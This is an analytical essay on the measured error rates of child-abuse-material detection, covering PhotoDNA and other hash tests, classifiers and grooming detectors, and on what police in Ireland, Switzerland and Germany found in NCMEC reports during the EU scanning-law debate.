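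Nobody could simply repeat the 2020 calculation, because the bundling of viral material began in 2024 and the same user behaviour now produces fewer duplicate reports. Consistent with this, the share of unique files in NCMEC's totals for all companies has risen. Meineck gives 22 million unique files out of 85 million for 2021, or 26%, and the 2025 counts of images and videos give about 39%. Outside researchers have to rely on such disclosures. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), for instance, builds its dataset from the published figures of about thirty organisations.

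### What a perfect detector would still get wrong

The base-rate formula covers only detector errors. If the false positive rate is zero, precision is 100% no matter how rare the target is. A perfect detector running on Microsoft's 2024 traffic would flag the 26,000 CSAM items and nothing else.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of these items were lawful in context, 2,000 were lawful where the sender lived, 1,000 came from hijacked accounts and 9,000 arrived without usable data. Police could then pursue only half of the 26,000 reports, and improving the detector would not change that.

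Limiting the scan to suspects would cut detector errors, but it would do nothing about a missing IP address.

The formula can account for lawful context if the target is defined as a crime instead of a kind of picture. The teenagers' pictures then count as innocent items, and the detector will flag them at about the same rate as criminal ones, because they look the same. If one item in a million were a lawful lookalike, Microsoft's perfect detector would flag 9,600 of them along with the 26,000 criminal items, and precision could not exceed 73%. Higher precision would require information from outside the picture, such as the conversation around it, so the software would have to read more of people's private messages.

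This also works for different national laws, if each user's own law defines the target. It does not work for hijacked accounts or for reports that investigators cannot follow up, because whether an account holder is innocent and whether a report contains an IP address are not properties of the scanned item.

### The wide and the narrow count

EDRi's reply to ECLAG uses "false positive" in the wide sense. It says that NCMEC's reports contain many false positives, gives beach photos and voluntary sexting as examples, and then immediately cites the low share of reports that Irish police could use and Meta's findings about copies and motives. ECLAG uses the narrow sense, asking how much of the flagged content is CSAM. It argues that a company reviewer and then a trained analyst are very unlikely to both misread a picture.

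There is a decent case for the wide count. A person whose lawful photo ends up with the police has the same problem whether the software misread the photo or the law at home treats it differently. According to EDRi, Irish police kept personal data even from reports they had judged not to be CSAM. ECLAG's second check is also weaker for Europeans than it sounds. According to a Commission report quoted by Meineck, NCMEC could not examine reports from outside the United States in the same way because there were too many.

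But the wide count includes failures that the software didn't cause. By that count, xAI's detector would have been wrong more than 90% of the time, then improved enormously when the company filled in the missing user data. A large share of irrelevant reports in Irish, Swiss or German police figures is evidence of waste and of intrusion into innocent people's lives, but it can't be used in the formula as an error rate.

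Companies' figures come closer to the narrow count but don't match it. Google and Yubo told the Commission what share of automatic flags their reviewers did not confirm, which is a fair measure of detector error if the reviewers are right. Meta counted the content it restored and the account actions it reversed on appeal, as a share of all the content it had acted on. That method counts a successful appeal by the owner of a hijacked account as an error even though the detector classified the picture correctly, and it misses a misclassified beach photo unless the user appeals.

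## Measured error rates of the detectors

Hash matching is the easiest kind of detection to test, because a tester can compare the flagged picture with the listed one. Classifiers for new pictures are harder to test, and software that looks for grooming is harder still.

### Exact and near matches

Exact matching with a cryptographic hash such as MD5 uses no threshold. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so two different files will practically never share one by accident. If a match is wrong, the most likely cause is a mistaken entry on the hash list.

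PhotoDNA also finds altered copies by measuring how far apart two hashes are. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm, so Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together its likely steps from what its makers have disclosed. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, which removes most of the detail. It then covers the picture with 36 overlapping squares and describes each with four numbers, which measure how strongly the brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically. The resulting hash is a row of 144 numbers between 0 and 255.

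To compare two pictures with rows x and y, the software can compute the ordinary geometric distance between them:

distance = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²)

Identical pictures have a distance of 0. At a distance of 150, corresponding numbers in the two rows typically differ by about 12. The operator sets a threshold, and any two pictures closer than that count as a match. PDQ, which Meta released for anyone to use in 2019, works the same way, but its hash is 256 bits long and the distance is the number of bits that differ.

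Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses, a hard set because the photos look alike. He made altered copies of each photo, then counted how many copies PhotoDNA still matched to the original and how many photos matched a different photo. For the cropped copies in the table, he removed nine rows and nine columns of pixels from photos 400 pixels long.

| Threshold | Recompressed copies matched | Cropped copies matched | Photos matching a different photo |
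|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.6% | 0.05% | 0 |
| 150 | 98.8% | 16.5% | 0 |
| 175 | 99.6% | 56.0% | 0 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 85.5% | 0 |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.6% |

Compression hardly affects PhotoDNA's matching, but cropping does. When Steinebach removed 19 rows and columns instead of nine, PhotoDNA matched none of the copies at a threshold of 175 and only 38% at 300. Raising the threshold further finds more copies but also produces more false matches, and at 500 almost one photo in five matched a different one. Steinebach considered 150 to 175 a good compromise, but warned that a service checking billions of pictures against a large list might need a lower threshold and have to accept missing more copies.

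Police who search seized computers face the same choice, though less is at stake for people outside the investigation. According to earlier work cited in *PHASER*, a paper on an open-source tool for evaluating perceptual hashes, a false positive rate of 1% is too high even for these searches because the false matches would overwhelm the examiner.

### The claim of one in 50 billion

The European Commission puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion "on the basis of testing". Its source is the 2019 testimony to the US Congress of Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) found no explanation in that testimony of how he arrived at the number. They also quote a requirement that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008, a year before PhotoDNA existed, that the technology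 should misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. The number was therefore a design target before Farid presented it to Congress as a property of the finished product.

There are also two claims of one in a trillion. Steinebach attributes one to an NCMEC study of PhotoDNA and suspects that it mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions. The other is Apple's and concerns accounts rather than single pictures. Apple designed its own perceptual hash, NeuralHash, for a phone-scanning plan that it announced in 2021 and later withdrew. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year, but the system would have flagged an account only after roughly 30 matches. A hash that errs fairly often on single pictures could still meet that standard, as long as its errors were not concentrated on the same accounts.

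Nobody could have confirmed the figure of 1 in 50 billion just by counting mistakes. A tester who runs n innocent pictures through a detector and sees no false match can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Supporting a rate of 1 in 50 billion this way would take 150 billion innocent pictures, more than Microsoft would scan in 15 years at its 2024 volume. The claim is much easier to test if it concerns pairs of pictures, because 550,000 pictures form about 150 billion pairs.

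The published tests all count false matches between pairs of images. Steinebach took 600 pictures at random from a set of 160,000 everyday photos and compared each with all the others. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photo. The next closest, at 221, seemed to be two shots from the same series. There were no false matches at his recommended thresholds.

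Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran a much larger test with a leaked copy of PhotoDNA. They compared every pair among 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, about 20 billion pairs. At a threshold of 150 they found one false match, and at 175 they found 32. The same number of photos without people produced no false matches. Faces resemble one another once the software has shrunk and simplified them, so their hashes are close together.

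The error rate per pair of faces was about 1 in 20 billion at the stricter threshold of 150 and 1 in 600 million at the looser threshold of 175. The first figure is surprisingly close to the old claim, although it rests on a single false match. But a scanner compares each photo with a whole list. If the list holds a million pictures, a face photo has about a million chances of a false match, so the rate per photo is roughly 1 in 20,000 at the stricter threshold and 1 in 600 at the looser one. The 2008 requirement concerned images rather than pairs, and on that reading PhotoDNA's error rate in this test was more than two million times too high.

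Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present the same calculation as an effect of scale, estimating that between 0.5% and 16% of face photos would have a false match at 100 million images. This can mislead, because the rate grows with scale only when each photo is compared with every other photo, as in their model. In a scanning service, the rate would grow with the length of the list that photos are checked against, but not with the number of users' photos scanned.

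It is also unclear how well tests on celebrity portraits predict error rates when private photos are compared with pictures of abuse. The two researchers asked organisations that hold CSAM for access but had received no positive answer when they submitted the paper. They acknowledge that real error rates may be somewhat lower, but say that their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use and that Apple reproduced all their NeuralHash results. NeuralHash gave the same hash to two different face photos in 12 cases, more than PhotoDNA's single false match at a threshold of 150 but fewer than its 32 at 175. Offenders often blur faces to hide who they are, and when the researchers blurred the photos heavily, the number of NeuralHash matches rose to 270.

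The same test found that PhotoDNA missed 24% of near-identical face photos at a threshold of 150, whereas Steinebach found that it missed about 1% of recompressed copies. Part of the gap arises because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted photos of the same person in a very similar pose as copies, and it is debatable whether a tool for finding copies should match those.

Independent tests of this kind are rare. When McKeown and Buchanan (2023) tested PDQ, NeuralHash and other hashes on a million images, they noted how little public evaluation existed.

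### What the companies told the Commission

The companies have something no outside researcher has, which is the outcome of matching real traffic against the real lists. The European Commission published these error rates in November 2025:

| Company | What the company counted | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm, as a share of all hash matches | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) |
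| Meta | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of items acted on | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) |
| Yubo | Flags for new material and grooming on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |
| LinkedIn | Account restrictions reversed, as a share of appeals | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) |
| Microsoft | No rate, for lack of data | – | – |

None of these figures is strictly a false positive rate, because none has the number of innocent items as its denominator. Google's 0.54% is a share of flags. If its ten wrong flags came from scanning 100 million innocent items, its false positive rate was 1 in 10 million, and if they came from scanning 10 billion, it was 1 in a billion. Google hasn't told the Commission which rate is closer to the true one.

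The figure is still good evidence that Google's hash matching is right about 99 times in 100 when it flags a picture. Amazon's scan of AI training data also used hash matching, but with a loose threshold, and 99.6% of its reports were false. Hash matching therefore has no single error rate, and a company that doesn't disclose its threshold tells outsiders little about its errors.

Meta's figure counts only successful appeals. In 2024 users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million items, or 5%, and Meta restored about 1,800 of those. Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the other 95% were mistakes. If the error rate was the same for them as for the appealed items, there were about 35,000 errors in total. That is probably too high, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, although some of them will give up on an account or be too frightened to contest such an accusation.

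Earlier figures show how much appeals can affect the restoration rate. In 2022 Meta restored 3,700 of 6.6 million items, or 0.06%, after 29,000 appeals. In 2023 the rate was more than five times as high, but the number of appeals had grown almost ninefold. The detector may have become worse, or more users may have learned how to appeal. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider Meta's 0.12% consistent with their own estimates, but the similarity is a coincidence, because they estimated shares of all photos and Meta's figure is a share of the items it acted on.

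LinkedIn once published enough data for a strict calculation of the false positive rate. According to the Commission's first report on the scanning rules, which the Council of the EU circulated in 2023, LinkedIn processed about 8 million files from the EU in the second half of 2021. Staff reviewed 75 of them as possible CSAM and confirmed 31, which is the source of the 41% that EDRi cites. If the 75 were all the files flagged, 44 of about 8 million innocent files were false positives, or about one in 180,000.

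LinkedIn's false positive rate was higher than the base rate of one in 260,000 in the same files, so most flags were wrong, as the precision formula predicts. At an error rate of 1 in 50 billion, LinkedIn would have had to process more than two trillion files to collect 44 errors. The comparison is a little unfair to PhotoDNA, because some of the 44 may have been listed pictures that a reviewer judged lawful, and because 25 of the 31 confirmed files were new material, so LinkedIn must have found some files by means other than recognising a listed picture.

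### Classifiers for new pictures

Prosecutors at ZAC NRW, the cybercrime unit of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, trained a neural network in their research project AIRA to sort the enormous numbers of pictures found on seized computers and phones. The unit's *Stellungnahme zu der Anhörung von Sachverständigen des Rechtsausschusses am 18. Januar 2023* (2023), a statement to the state parliament, describes the network's accuracy as close to a human's but gives no figure. A German Bundestag document mentions hit rates of 90% or more. According to Wilde, the unit's internal research on such classifiers found false positive rates of 5 to 7%.

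The researchers deliberately accepted a false positive rate of 5 to 7 per cent, much higher than the rates for hash matching, so that the classifiers would miss as little as possible. An investigator with a warrant worries more about missing evidence than about looking at a harmless photo. Suppose a suspect's computer holds a million pictures, 100,000 of them CSAM, and the classifier catches 95% of the CSAM and wrongly flags 6% of the rest. It flags 95,000 pictures correctly and 54,000 wrongly. The investigator then opens 149,000 pictures instead of a million, and nearly two in three of them are CSAM.

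On Microsoft's 9.6 billion items, the same classifiers would raise between 480 and 670 million false flags, against at most 26,000 true ones. Fewer than one flag in 18,000 would be correct. This isn't a forecast, because no company would scan private messages at that setting. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 20,000. That would require a stricter threshold, which would miss more abuse. ZAC NRW's published material does not show how much recall would remain.

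In *AI for the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Materials in Germany*, a 2024 talk, Saarland University law professor Brodowski reports similar figures for a German system used on seized material, with over 95% of the CSAM detected, under 10% false positives, and precision above 90%. The last two figures are equivalent if "false positives" means the share of flags that are wrong. Brodowski thinks some misses are tolerable in an investigation, because a suspect with thousands of illegal pictures is caught even if the software overlooks a few. That reasoning doesn't apply to scanning everyone's messages, where a single picture may be the only evidence against a person.

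The Commission's 2025 report again treats precision and the false positive rate as the same measure when it says Thorn's classifier reaches 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true of the same test only if about one picture in ten in that test was CSAM.

Recent academic tests rarely involve CSAM itself, since researchers can't lawfully hold it. The nearest is *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), which tested how well software can find ordinary pictures of children, in order to remove them from the data used to train image generators. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reports that the researchers tried more than twenty methods. These are some of the best results on two sets of pictures:

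| Method | Set of pictures | Children found | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, picture only | CC3M-10k | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| LLaVA-7B, picture and caption | CC3M-10k | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| Amazon Rekognition, picture only | LAION-Face-2k | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| Amazon Rekognition with DeepSeek-V3, picture and caption | LAION-Face-2k | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

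Detecting six more of every hundred children tripled the false positive rate on the first set and nearly doubled it on the second. Children were also common in these sets. The figures imply that between 12% and 17% of the pictures showed a child.

A CSAM classifier would do better than this because it also looks for nudity and sexual acts, which rules out most family photos. But it must also judge age, and error rates of 7 to 35% for detecting whether a child is present suggest that judging age is still unreliable. *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, repeats an earlier estimate that machine learning detects CSAM with an accuracy of 70 to 85%. That estimate can't be converted into a false positive rate without knowing what share of the images were CSAM.

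### Grooming

Yubo's figures are the only ones in the Commission's table that cover conversations, and they also include new pictures. Yubo identified 3,742 cases of grooming and 742 of new material in 2024, so its 13% error rate mostly reflects grooming. The Commission also reports this as 87% accuracy, meaning that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flags. Grooming is presumably more common on an app for teenagers than on a general messaging service, so the same software would have lower precision there, even if it made no more mistakes per conversation.

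The Commission also cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which machine-learning methods for detecting grooming reached an accuracy of 92%. This is a different measure, the share of all test conversations that the software labelled correctly. Suppose a method is right about 92% of grooming conversations and 92% of innocent ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is grooming, only about one in 870 flagged conversations would be grooming.

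Detectors also miss grooming. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025), Bihani and Rayz tested language models on chats in which offenders talked to real victims, police officers or decoys posing as children. The models failed to recognise grooming when the offender wrote indirectly or in code. A company could lower its threshold to catch more of these conversations, but teenagers and adults also normally write to each other indirectly, so most of the extra flags would fall on innocent people.

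*Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025), a review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, found only 33 empirical studies on using AI to detect or investigate child sexual abuse in more than 14 years of publications.

### Testing on pictures nobody has identified

More studies would not help with new material if Wilde is right that nobody can assemble a representative sample of it. A test set can contain only pictures that somebody has found, and the others may look different. She cites the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1953, building on work with Alan Turing, that one can estimate from a sample roughly how much remains unseen, but not what it is. Even that estimate assumes that the unseen part does not change, whereas offenders change their behaviour to avoid detection.

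The objection applies to the Commission's proposal for a permanent law. The proposal requires detection technology to be "sufficiently reliable", and its recitals call for regular checks of false positive and false negative rates on representative samples. Wilde concludes that the law would set a standard for new material that nobody could check, and she wants researchers to stop trying to check it.

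Her conclusion is too strong for false positives, which can be measured with innocent pictures alone. A company can run a classifier on ordinary traffic, have reviewers look only at what it flags, and divide the number of false flags by the number of items scanned. At a false positive rate of one in a million, ten million pictures would produce about ten false flags to review. Google and Yubo already run classifiers and review flags, so the main missing figure is the number of items scanned. Some flags would remain in dispute because of borderline ages, so the result would be a range, but that is better than no estimate.

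Recall is much harder to measure. Auditing a random sample of the traffic that the classifier did not flag would answer Wilde, but the sample would have to be very large. If CSAM makes up 2.7 items per million, as in Microsoft's count, and the classifier misses a fifth of it, about one unflagged item in 1.9 million is a miss. To find ten misses, reviewers would have to open about 18.5 million private pictures, nearly all of them innocent. At ten seconds each, that would take about thirty people a full year, and the recall would still be uncertain, somewhere between about 70% and 90%.

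The audit is possible in principle, and even affordable, but strangers would have to look through more private photos than most false positives would expose. Reviewers could reduce the work by focusing on pictures that scored just below the threshold. That only helps if the missed pictures score high, and the German classifiers' tendency to flag flowers suggests that scores don't always reflect what a picture shows.

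A tester could also stop updating a classifier, collect the new pictures that police find over the next year through victims' statements and seized devices, and measure how many of them it would have flagged. This doesn't require searching innocent people's messages. But the sample would contain only abuse that came to light some other way, so the test would provide little evidence of how well the classifier detects abuse of victims nobody has noticed, who are the main reason to look for new material.

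Results from both methods also become outdated. According to the Commission, NCMEC's reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Recall measured before that increase may not hold for AI-generated images.

Wilde's practical proposal holds up better against these replies than her claim of impossibility. She would let a law require detection of known material, with companies measuring their errors on unfiltered traffic and publishing them periodically. Nobody could order detection of new material until someone had registered a plan stating who would establish the truth about the flagged and unflagged pictures, how and when. The random audit and the one-year wait are both plans of this kind, and a regulator could at least compare their drawbacks. The Council's November 2025 position omits compulsory detection but would require the Commission to assess within three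 years whether the technology is reliable enough for it. Companies could supply the false positive part of that assessment now by publishing how many items they scan. To measure recall, the Commission would have to choose between a biased sample and a very intrusive one.

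## What police in Ireland, Switzerland and Germany found in the reports

A company's error rate counts only the mistakes found by its own staff or through users' appeals. Police then assess whether the company's reports contain a crime they can investigate. In figures from Ireland, Switzerland and Germany, the share of reports that did not ranges from 11% to about 90%, mostly because the three police forces counted different things.

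### Ireland

In March 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the Irish police what became of the reports they receive from NCMEC. The unit that handles online child exploitation replied in October, and ICCL published the answers a year later in *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022). The unit had received 4,192 reports in 2020 and gave these counts:

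| Police label | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| IP address "could not be progressed further" | 940 | 22.4% |
| Child abuse material | 852 | 20.3% |
| Below the threshold | 606 | 14.5% |
| Age undetermined | 506 | 12.1% |
| Not child abuse material | 471 | 11.2% |
| Actionable | 409 | 9.8% |
| Viral | 333 | 7.9% |
| Self-generated | 75 | 1.8% |
| Adult | 51 | 1.2% |

The police added that 265 files were "completed" out of the 409 actionable reports. ICCL asked what "actionable", "completed" and "below the threshold" meant, but had not received an answer when it published the letter.

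The eight labels other than "adult" add up to exactly 4,192. This strongly suggests that each report had one main label and that the 51 "adult" reports were already counted under one of the eight. ICCL had wondered whether the 471 included them, and they probably did, since the police named adult content among the things they dismiss.

*News from Ireland question effectiveness and lawfulness of online scanning* (EDRi, 2022) cites the most quoted number from the letter, that "just 20%" of the reports were CSAM, as evidence that the scanning tools are inaccurate. That 20% counts only the 852 reports labelled as child abuse material. If each report had one main label, the 409 actionable reports are not among those 852. The police presumably called a report actionable because they suspected a real offence, so the share with something criminal in it was probably closer to 30%, or 1,261 reports.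 This reflects better on the scanners than on the police, who apparently recognised CSAM in 852 reports without classing any of them as actionable, and gave no reason.

Most of the remaining reports are hard to call false. Police could not follow up the 940 with a useless IP address, and did not say what the files showed. A "viral" file is probably real CSAM that has been widely shared, and a "self-generated" one is probably a picture taken by a minor. In both cases the software may well have recognised the picture correctly. For the 506 pictures of people of uncertain age, nobody knows whether the software was right. "Below the threshold" could mean not bad enough to be illegal, or illegal but not serious enough to pursue.

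The 471 reports are the most certain count of innocent material. The police gave the examples of children playing on a beach, topless or nudist pictures, and adult content. If these were the only detector errors, the software was wrong in 11% of the reports. Adding the 606 and the 506 raises the share to 38%, and adding the 940 as well raises it to 60%. The Irish letter is consistent with any share in that range, so it can't be used to show that the scanners are either good or bad.

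The Irish police did not count how many reports contained the same file, and the unit kept no figures on prosecutions or convictions. According to a later police statement in RTÉ's *Data Protection Commission asked to investigate garda data retention*, officers create no crime record if they find no offence, although the unit keeps some data on the people concerned.

The police received 2,848 reports in 2017, 6,812 in 2018 and 3,888 in 2019, and about 3,500 in 2021 by October. Cox reports in *No prosecutions against social media companies over child abuse images* that a parliamentary committee heard they received 25,000 in 2025, almost double the 2024 figure. That is about six times the 2020 total. There is little reason to expect that the mix of reports is the same as in 2020, since reports of grooming have multiplied and police were also investigating 200 reports of suspected abuse images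 linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. If the mix were the same, some 2,800 of the 25,000 would be confirmed as innocent.

### Switzerland

In 2019 the Swiss newspaper *SonntagsZeitung* reported that fedpol, the federal police, had received 9,000 pictures the previous year and that about 10% of them were criminal. The rest were ordinary photos, such as families at the beach, according to *US apps send thousands of private photos to Swiss police*, SWI swissinfo.ch's English summary of the story.

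The Swiss figure is a share of pictures, whereas the Irish police counted reports, and one report can contain many pictures. Suppose a company reports a user who uploaded ten holiday photos and one picture of abuse. The report is relevant even though 91% of the pictures in it are innocent. The Swiss share of relevant reports could therefore be much higher than the 10% share of relevant pictures, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many pictures each report contained.

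SWI swissinfo.ch describes software that screens photos for children and bare skin. That sounds like a classifier, and one that looked for only those two things would flag many beach photos. But the description may be loose, because it includes photos sent over WhatsApp, which encrypts messages end to end, and Breyer points out that the voluntary scanning never covered encrypted chats. If most of the 9,000 pictures were hash matches, a 90% share of family photos would be much harder to explain.

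Campaigners against scanning also attribute to fedpol the claim that 80% of reports are not criminally relevant. The figure is usually quoted without a year or a number of reports, so it can't be checked against the newspaper's 90% or compared with other countries' shares.

Fedpol received a record 16,750 reports from the United States in 2025, according to World Radio Switzerland's *US NGO discovers Swiss child abuse cases*, which does not give the number that were relevant. Fedpol's (2026) announcement of its annual report for 2025 does not mention NCMEC. There is therefore little evidence of what share of the reports to Switzerland are irrelevant today, beyond a press figure from 2019.

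According to the same radio report, Swiss police learned of a former childcare worker, whom they suspect of abusing at least 15 young children, only through a tip from the United States. One such report among thousands barely changes the percentage, so a low share can still include serious cases.

### Germany

Germany has by far the best figures, because the federal police, the BKA, publish the number of reports and how many were criminally relevant every year. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), a press release from the interior ministry and the BKA. The other 99,375 (48.3%), or about 270 a day, were not.

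| Year | Reports from NCMEC | Criminally relevant | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 50.4% |
| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 48.3% |

The total nearly quadrupled in four years, from 55,635 in 2020. The relevant share was just under half in 2023, although people often describe it as "just over half" in both years, as members of the far-right AfD party did in questions to the government in 2025. Between the two years, relevant reports grew by 19% and irrelevant ones by 9%, a modest improvement.

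The BKA's officers apply this label before they work out which part of the country is responsible, so a missing IP address should not by itself make a report irrelevant. Unless the BKA's practice differs from its description, the 48.3% does not include the kind of report that Ireland labels "could not be progressed further". In Germany, reports that cannot be taken further should appear later, among those that passed the first check.

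The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that the reports of 2024 led the agency to forward cases to the state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is one forwarded case for every 6.6 relevant reports. Münch also said that 75% of leads identify a suspect and that he would expect 95% if internet companies had to store IP addresses for three months. If by leads he meant the relevant reports, about 80,000 of them identified somebody, or five for each forwarded case. That is quite possible because many reports can concern one user, as Sweden told the European Commission. But heise online does not say how the BKA counts a case, and some relevant reports may have gone no further.

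A relevant report also doesn't establish that the person reported is guilty. *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025), the German government's reply to the AfD, gives examples. A phone can automatically save a picture from a group chat, leaving its owner with CSAM they didn't want. Parents who find such a picture on their child's phone may forward it to a teacher as a warning. Reports about these people would presumably count as relevant, because the picture itself is illegal. Since a change in the law in 2024, prosecutors can again drop such cases as minor.

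According to heise online, 40% of the suspects in German cases of child and youth pornography are children or adolescents themselves, some of whom had filmed themselves and shared the result. The relevant half of the reports therefore includes many people whom few would describe as the target of the scanning, and a count of the burden on innocent or nearly innocent people should include them as well as those in the irrelevant half.

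The number of relevant reports that end in a conviction is unknown. The government told the AfD that it had no data on how many cases prosecutors had dropped under the new rule, because the official statistics do not break down completed cases by offence. The police crime statistics don't include outcomes either, because the police record a case when they pass it to the prosecutors and do not follow it afterwards. The German broadcaster DW reported from the BKA's survey for 2025 that cases of sexual abuse of children under 14 rose to 17,126, from 16,354 the year before. This figure counts suspected crimes from every source, including complaints by families, so it doesn't show whether NCMEC's reports became more or less accurate.

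The BKA's own label can also be wrong. In 2025 it told Flokinet, a web hosting company, that its servers held criminally relevant content and urgently asked it to remove two videos. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) found that one was a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer and the other a song by a Spanish opera singer. The BKA had collected the links automatically from criminal platforms, and apparently nobody had watched the videos. It withdrew the request four days later. This was not an NCMEC report, and the officers who sort those reports may well be more careful, but the BKA uses automation there too. According to heise online, it keeps a database of hashes of known material so that officers don't have to look at every picture. For the pictures they don't look at, the police judgement is itself a hash match, so it isn't an independent check on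 the company's.

### The four months without an EU exemption

Two days before the EU exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, the BKA warned of a drastic fall in reports. The German detectives' union BDK argued that Europe was letting a working source of investigations disappear without a replacement. The child protection organisation ECPAT (2026) noted that reports fell by 58% during an earlier legal gap in 2021.

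*Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC in June, and well over 10,000 a month. If the figure of 500 is accurate, the fall from the 2024 average of 562 a day was at most 11%. The interior ministry gave monthly counts to Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, and the BKA's press office gave slightly different ones to Meister. Both sets showed a small decline.

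In May Münch told the press that reports had noticeably decreased since the regulation ended, and warned that police could not make up for the loss if the trend continued, according to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*. In June the BKA told Meister that the numbers regularly fluctuate a good deal and that it could not yet establish a concrete link between the decline and the end of the regulation. Meister concluded that the police's fears had been unfounded and that the EU law was unnecessary.

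Meister has the better case on the numbers. The Irish totals more than doubled in 2018 and fell by 43% the year after without any change in the law, so an 11% fall over a few months is well within the range of past variation. The osna.fm article went further than Münch and wrongly described NCMEC's reports as having been discontinued. The lapse could still have had a small effect. Reports take time to travel from the company through NCMEC to the BKA, so some of those that arrived in April and May probably concerned uploads from before the lapse.

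Meister's conclusion about the law goes too far, though. Reports kept coming because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue to scan, relying on other legal grounds such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. This shows that the companies were willing to scan without the exemption, but it doesn't settle whether doing so was legal. Meister himself notes that the ePrivacy Directive forbids monitoring messages without users' consent. If a court had ruled against the companies, the number of reports would presumably have fallen sharply.

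Breyer, citing Commission figures, put private messages at 36% of all reports in 2024 and reckoned that the end of the exemption could cut the total by that much. In Germany that would have meant about 360 reports a day instead of more than 500. ECPAT cites a larger drop of 58%, which doesn't show in Germany's yearly totals. The BKA received 78,601 reports in 2021, up 41% on 2020. But the 2021 gap covered only part of the year, so reports could have fallen sharply and then rebounded enough to raise the yearly total.

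The lapse did not show whether scanning private messages or public posts produces more irrelevant reports, because the big companies went on scanning as before. The share of relevant reports stayed at just over half. If companies had stopped scanning private messages but continued scanning public posts, a change in that share would have answered this question.

### Whether the police shares are an error rate

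Vogtschmidt called nearly half of the German reports "Falschmeldungen", or false reports, and EDRi used the Irish figures in much the same way. Taken literally, this would mean the software is wrong in about half the cases it reports. But Google told the Commission that its reviewers failed to confirm only 0.54% of its hash matches in 2024, and Meta said it restored 0.12% of the items it had acted on. If both the police and the companies counted properly, they must have been counting different things.

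Users appealed against about 76,900 of Meta's decisions in 2024, and Meta reversed about 1,800 (2.3%). If half of the flagged items had been harmless, and innocent users were at least as likely to appeal as guilty ones, Meta should have reversed more than 38,000. To reverse only 1,800, it would have had to wrongly reject some 95% of the justified appeals, which is hard to believe for harmless pictures such as beach photos. The low number of reversals is easier to explain if many of the pictures broke Meta's rules or American law but were legal in Germany. Meta would then have rejected the appeals, and the BKA would still have found the reports irrelevant.

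The companies' figures also cover only private messaging, while police receive reports about public posts and stored files as well. If Breyer's 36% applies to Germany and every report about a private message was relevant, three quarters of the other reports would have to be irrelevant to produce the BKA's 48.3%. Nobody has suggested that scanning works that badly on public posts, so the difference in coverage can't explain the gap by itself.

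Newer kinds of detection explain some of it. Yubo's moderators took no action on 13% of its flags for grooming and new material in 2024, the worst rate any company gave for that year. Even if every report to Germany came from software like Yubo's and included unconfirmed flags, which Yubo has no reason to forward, errors would account for only 13 of the 48 percentage points. Amazon's scan of AI training data did far worse, but its reports contained no user information, so few of them probably reached the BKA.

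The rest of the gap probably has several causes. One is how company reviewers, whose decisions determine Google's 0.54%, handle doubtful cases. American law gives them little reason to reject these cases, so they are likely to confirm a picture of someone who could be 17 or 19. The company then records a correct flag, while a German officer who can't establish that the person is a minor may record an irrelevant report. Confirming more doubtful cases therefore lowers a company's published error rate and raises the share of reports that police classify as irrelevant. This may explain some of the difference between 0.54% and 48.3%, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

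Copies of the same file also widen the gap. As a hypothetical example, if the shared hash list contained one video that is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany, and 40,000 people in Germany passed it on, the software would recognise every copy correctly and the company would record no errors. The BKA would receive up to 40,000 irrelevant reports, which is 40% of its irrelevant total for 2024. Copies did make up most of the content in Meta's reports from late 2020, before NCMEC began bundling viral files.

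Some reports begin with a user's complaint and involve no detector. EDRi allowed for this by writing that "many" of the Irish reports result from scanning. Neither the Irish nor the German police separate user complaints from scanning reports, so an irrelevant report may be a person's mistake.

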